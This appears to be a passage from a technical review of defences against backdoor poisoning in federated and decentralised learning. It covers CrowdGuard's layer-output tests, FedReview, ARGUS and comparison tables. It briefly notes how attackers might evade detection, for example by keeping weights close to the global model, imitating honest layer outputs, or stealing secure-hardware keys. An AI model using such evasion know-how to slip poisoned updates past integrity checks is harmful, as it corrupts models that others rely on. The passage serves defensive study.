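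FedReview worked well against the attack it was designed for, in which malicious clients try to ruin the model by sending enlarged updates that point in the wrong direction. Under this attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84.6% with FedReview and 10% without a defence. The paper does not test FedReview against backdoors. An attacker who keeps the loss on ordinary pictures low would not stand out in this ranking, and FLShield's failure without blending suggests that ranking single updates by loss is unreliable even with a separate score for each class.

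FedReview requires 100 model downloads per round, less than half as many as BaFFLe without caching. But the server and ten other clients receive each contributor's individual update.

### Single updates inside secure hardware

CrowdGuard, the defence by Rieger and colleagues, also has clients test one another's individual models, but inside trusted execution environments so that nobody can read the models. The server also combines the accepted models in such an environment, which hides them from the server's operator.

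CrowdGuard compares the outputs of every layer because Rieger and colleagues expect a backdoor to show up in the hidden layers even when the final predictions look normal. If it skipped some layers, an attacker could confine the changes to the skipped layers.

#### From layer outputs to one number per model

Suppose client $j$ is testing the local model of client $m$. The client runs a picture through the global model and through $m$'s model, and measures how far apart their outputs are in layer $l$. It does the same for its own local model, which it trusts, and divides the first distance by the second:

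$$\rho = \frac{d_l(L_m,G)}{d_l(L_j,G)}, \qquad h = \operatorname{sgn}(\rho-1)\,(\rho-1)^2.$$

If training changed both models' outputs equally, $\rho$ is 1 and $h$ is 0. If it changed $m$'s outputs 1.5 times as much as those of the client's own model, $h$ is 0.25, and if it changed them three times as much, $h$ is 4. Squaring exaggerates large differences. The client averages $h$ over its pictures in each class, separately for each layer.

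It makes this comparison once with Euclidean distance, which measures how far the outputs moved, and once with cosine distance, which measures how much their direction changed. For each distance, it then uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which the models differ most and reduce each model to its position along that direction.

#### Significance tests and pruning

The client now has one number per model and must decide whether any are suspicious. Rieger and colleagues assume that most models are honest, so the median should be honest too. If all models are honest, the distances above the median should look like those below it. The client compares the two sides with three statistical tests:

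- Student's t-test compares their means.
- Levene's test compares their variances.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares their whole distributions.

Each test uses a significance level of 1%. Two further rules flag single outliers, one based on the middle half of the values and the other on three standard deviations from the mean.

If any of the five checks finds something, the client splits the models into two clusters and removes the smaller one. It repeats the analysis on the remaining models until the checks find nothing more or it has removed almost half of all the models. Repeating the analysis helps when a round contains several different backdoors, since the most conspicuous one can hide the others at first. The client votes against every model it has removed, and the server filters the votes.

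A single client would probably raise false alarms fairly often. For normally distributed values, the usual interquartile-range rule flags about 0.7% of points as outliers, so with 20 honest models it would flag at least one in more than a tenth of rounds. The lack of false alarms in the published results must therefore be partly due to how the server combines the votes.

Lowering the significance level makes each test harder to trigger, so the defence rejects fewer honest models, although the paper claims it rejects more.

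#### The detection claims

Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard correctly identified every poisoned and every honest model in nearly all their experiments. The experiments covered pixel-pattern, label-flipping and semantic backdoors, combinations of two backdoors, and groups of 100 clients of which up to 49% were malicious. Attackers also tried to evade the defence by keeping their weights close to the global model or by imitating the layer outputs of an honestly trained model. Poisoned models with weights close to the global model were harder to detect, but CrowdGuard still detected them.

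Perfect results across so many settings are impressive, though most of the settings change one parameter of the same basic experiment. As with BaFFLe, it is still unclear how well the test works against attackers who pool a lot of data.

CrowdGuard's one reported failure came in the first round, when the global model still had random weights. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model, including the poisoned ones, but according to the results table, it rejected every honest model. The text must be right, because each client automatically accepts its own model and the final verdict is a list that at least one client submitted, so no verdict can reject every model. Accepting the poisoned models did no harm in this case, as backdoor accuracy stayed at 0% and CrowdGuard detected all the poisoned models from the next round onwards.

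#### Time, memory and trust in the hardware

Testing 20 models took a client 29.5 seconds on average, of which 19.7 went on running the pictures through the models. Without the secure environment, it took 18.1 seconds on the same processor and 12.8 with a graphics card. (The paper's discussion gives 25.5 seconds for the secure version, but the individual steps add up to about 29.5.)

These times come from a server with 512 GB of memory. A single model's layer outputs take up almost 1 GB for a client's 2,560 pictures, at 94,218 numbers per picture and four bytes per number. That is manageable for a hospital but hard for a phone, and Rieger and colleagues mainly consider cooperating institutions. With 20 clients that each download the 19 other models, the server also sends 380 models per round, more than it does in BaFFLe.

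Privacy depends on the hardware's security. Rieger and colleagues note that known attacks extract less than 100 bytes per second from secure environments, which is negligible compared with the size of a model. At that speed, stealing a 10 MB model would take more than a day. But stealing a 32-byte cryptographic key would take less than a second, and they acknowledge that an attacker could use a stolen key to fake a secure environment. They treat such attacks as out of scope.

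#### How other defences did in the same test

Rieger and colleagues compared CrowdGuard with other defences on CIFAR-10, with nine malicious clients out of 20.

| Defence | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 61.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 61.2% |
| Krum (keeps one central update) | 100% | 63.8% |
| Auror (clusters the updates once) | 80% | 68.4% |
| Differential privacy | 80% | 50.6% |
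| Median of the updates | 0% | 10% |
| FoolsGold | 0% | 10% |
| CrowdGuard | 0% | 62% |

The two defences with a main-task accuracy of 10% stopped the backdoor only by making the model useless, since random guessing among ten classes would be equally accurate.

The scheme of Zhao and colleagues did worse than no defence. Rieger and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on accuracy, which is probably part of the explanation, but the conditions also suited the scheme badly. Each of the 20 clients had pictures from a single class, and only two clients shared each class, so the server could not have found three suitable testers for any class. If it had picked three testers at random, at least two would have been malicious 42% of the time. The comparison covers a single round, and Rieger and colleagues do not say how they formed the sub-models. The result shows that the scheme can fail badly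 when data are extremely skewed and almost half of the clients are malicious, but not how it would do in the conditions it was designed for.

### Detection among neighbours, without a server

Decentralised learning has no server. Each participant, or node, trains a model, sends it to its neighbours in a network and averages the models it receives. Backdoors can spread quickly this way. In a network of 16 nodes with one attacker, backdoor accuracy averaged more than 60% across the honest nodes and more than 80% among the attacker's direct neighbours.

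Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, propose a defence called ARGUS for this setting. Like BaFFLe, it uses each participant's private data, but it looks for the trigger itself rather than for side effects:

1. For each possible label, a node searches for a small pattern that makes the received model give that label when the node adds the pattern to its own pictures. One picture per class is enough.
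2. If the best pattern works on a large enough share of the pictures, the node asks the sender's other neighbours for the patterns they found.
3. It rejects the model if at least a set number of them, κ, found a similar pattern.

Comparing the patterns that neighbours recover deals with false alarms caused by differences in their data. If an honest sender has mostly pictures of birds, its model may tend to predict "bird", and almost any pattern can then seem to work as a trigger. The pattern each neighbour finds depends on its own pictures and looks random to the others, whereas with a real backdoor all the neighbours recover parts of the same hidden pattern.

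Biswas and colleagues set the required similarity before training by simulating how similar random patterns would be, so the method needs no examples of the trigger. When nodes did not compare their search results, they still stopped the backdoors but rejected so many benign models that accuracy fell sharply on heterogeneous data. With the comparison, backdoor accuracy fell from over 70% to below 7% across three image datasets, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed within five percentage points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities.

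Malicious neighbours can protect an attacker by denying that they found anything, or try to frame an honest node by confirming a false alarm. ARGUS therefore requires every node to have at least κ + 1 honest neighbours, and κ should be higher than the expected number of attackers nearby. A node that keeps sending suspicious models eventually loses its neighbours' trust permanently, so ARGUS, unlike BaFFLe, can exclude attackers.

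ARGUS adds little traffic because the neighbours already exchange models and the patterns are small. The loss of privacy comes from the setting, where every neighbour receives individual models anyway.

The design targets triggers that consist of a small patch of pixels, so it is a useful complement to BaFFLe, whose test is tailored to semantic backdoors. A semantic trigger such as a striped wall behind a car has no fixed shape or position, so neighbours might not recover similar patterns from it. The search doesn't require a single client's model, so BaFFLe's clients could in principle run it on the global model and compare their patterns through the server, which would keep secure aggregation intact.

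### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Object tested | Signal | Secure aggregation | Attribution | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaFFLe | global model | unusual change in mistakes per class | compatible | all of the round's contributors | honest majority among the selected clients |
| Zhao and colleagues | average of a random group | accuracy per class | possible only within each group | one group, such as five clients | trusted server, honest testers for every class |
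| FLShield, clusters | average of similar updates | change in loss, worst class | incompatible in the basic version | one cluster | honest server, fewer than half of clients malicious |
| FLShield, blends | one update mixed with similar ones | change in loss, worst class | incompatible in the basic version | one client, less clearly if it attacks alone | honest server, fewer than half of clients malicious |
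| FedReview | single update | rank by overall loss | incompatible | one client | server and reviewers may read updates, most reviewers honest |
| CrowdGuard | single local model | outputs of all layers | secure hardware takes its place | one client | secure hardware, fewer than half of clients malicious |
| ARGUS | a neighbour's model | similar reconstructed triggers | incompatible | one neighbour | at least κ + 1 honest neighbours per node |
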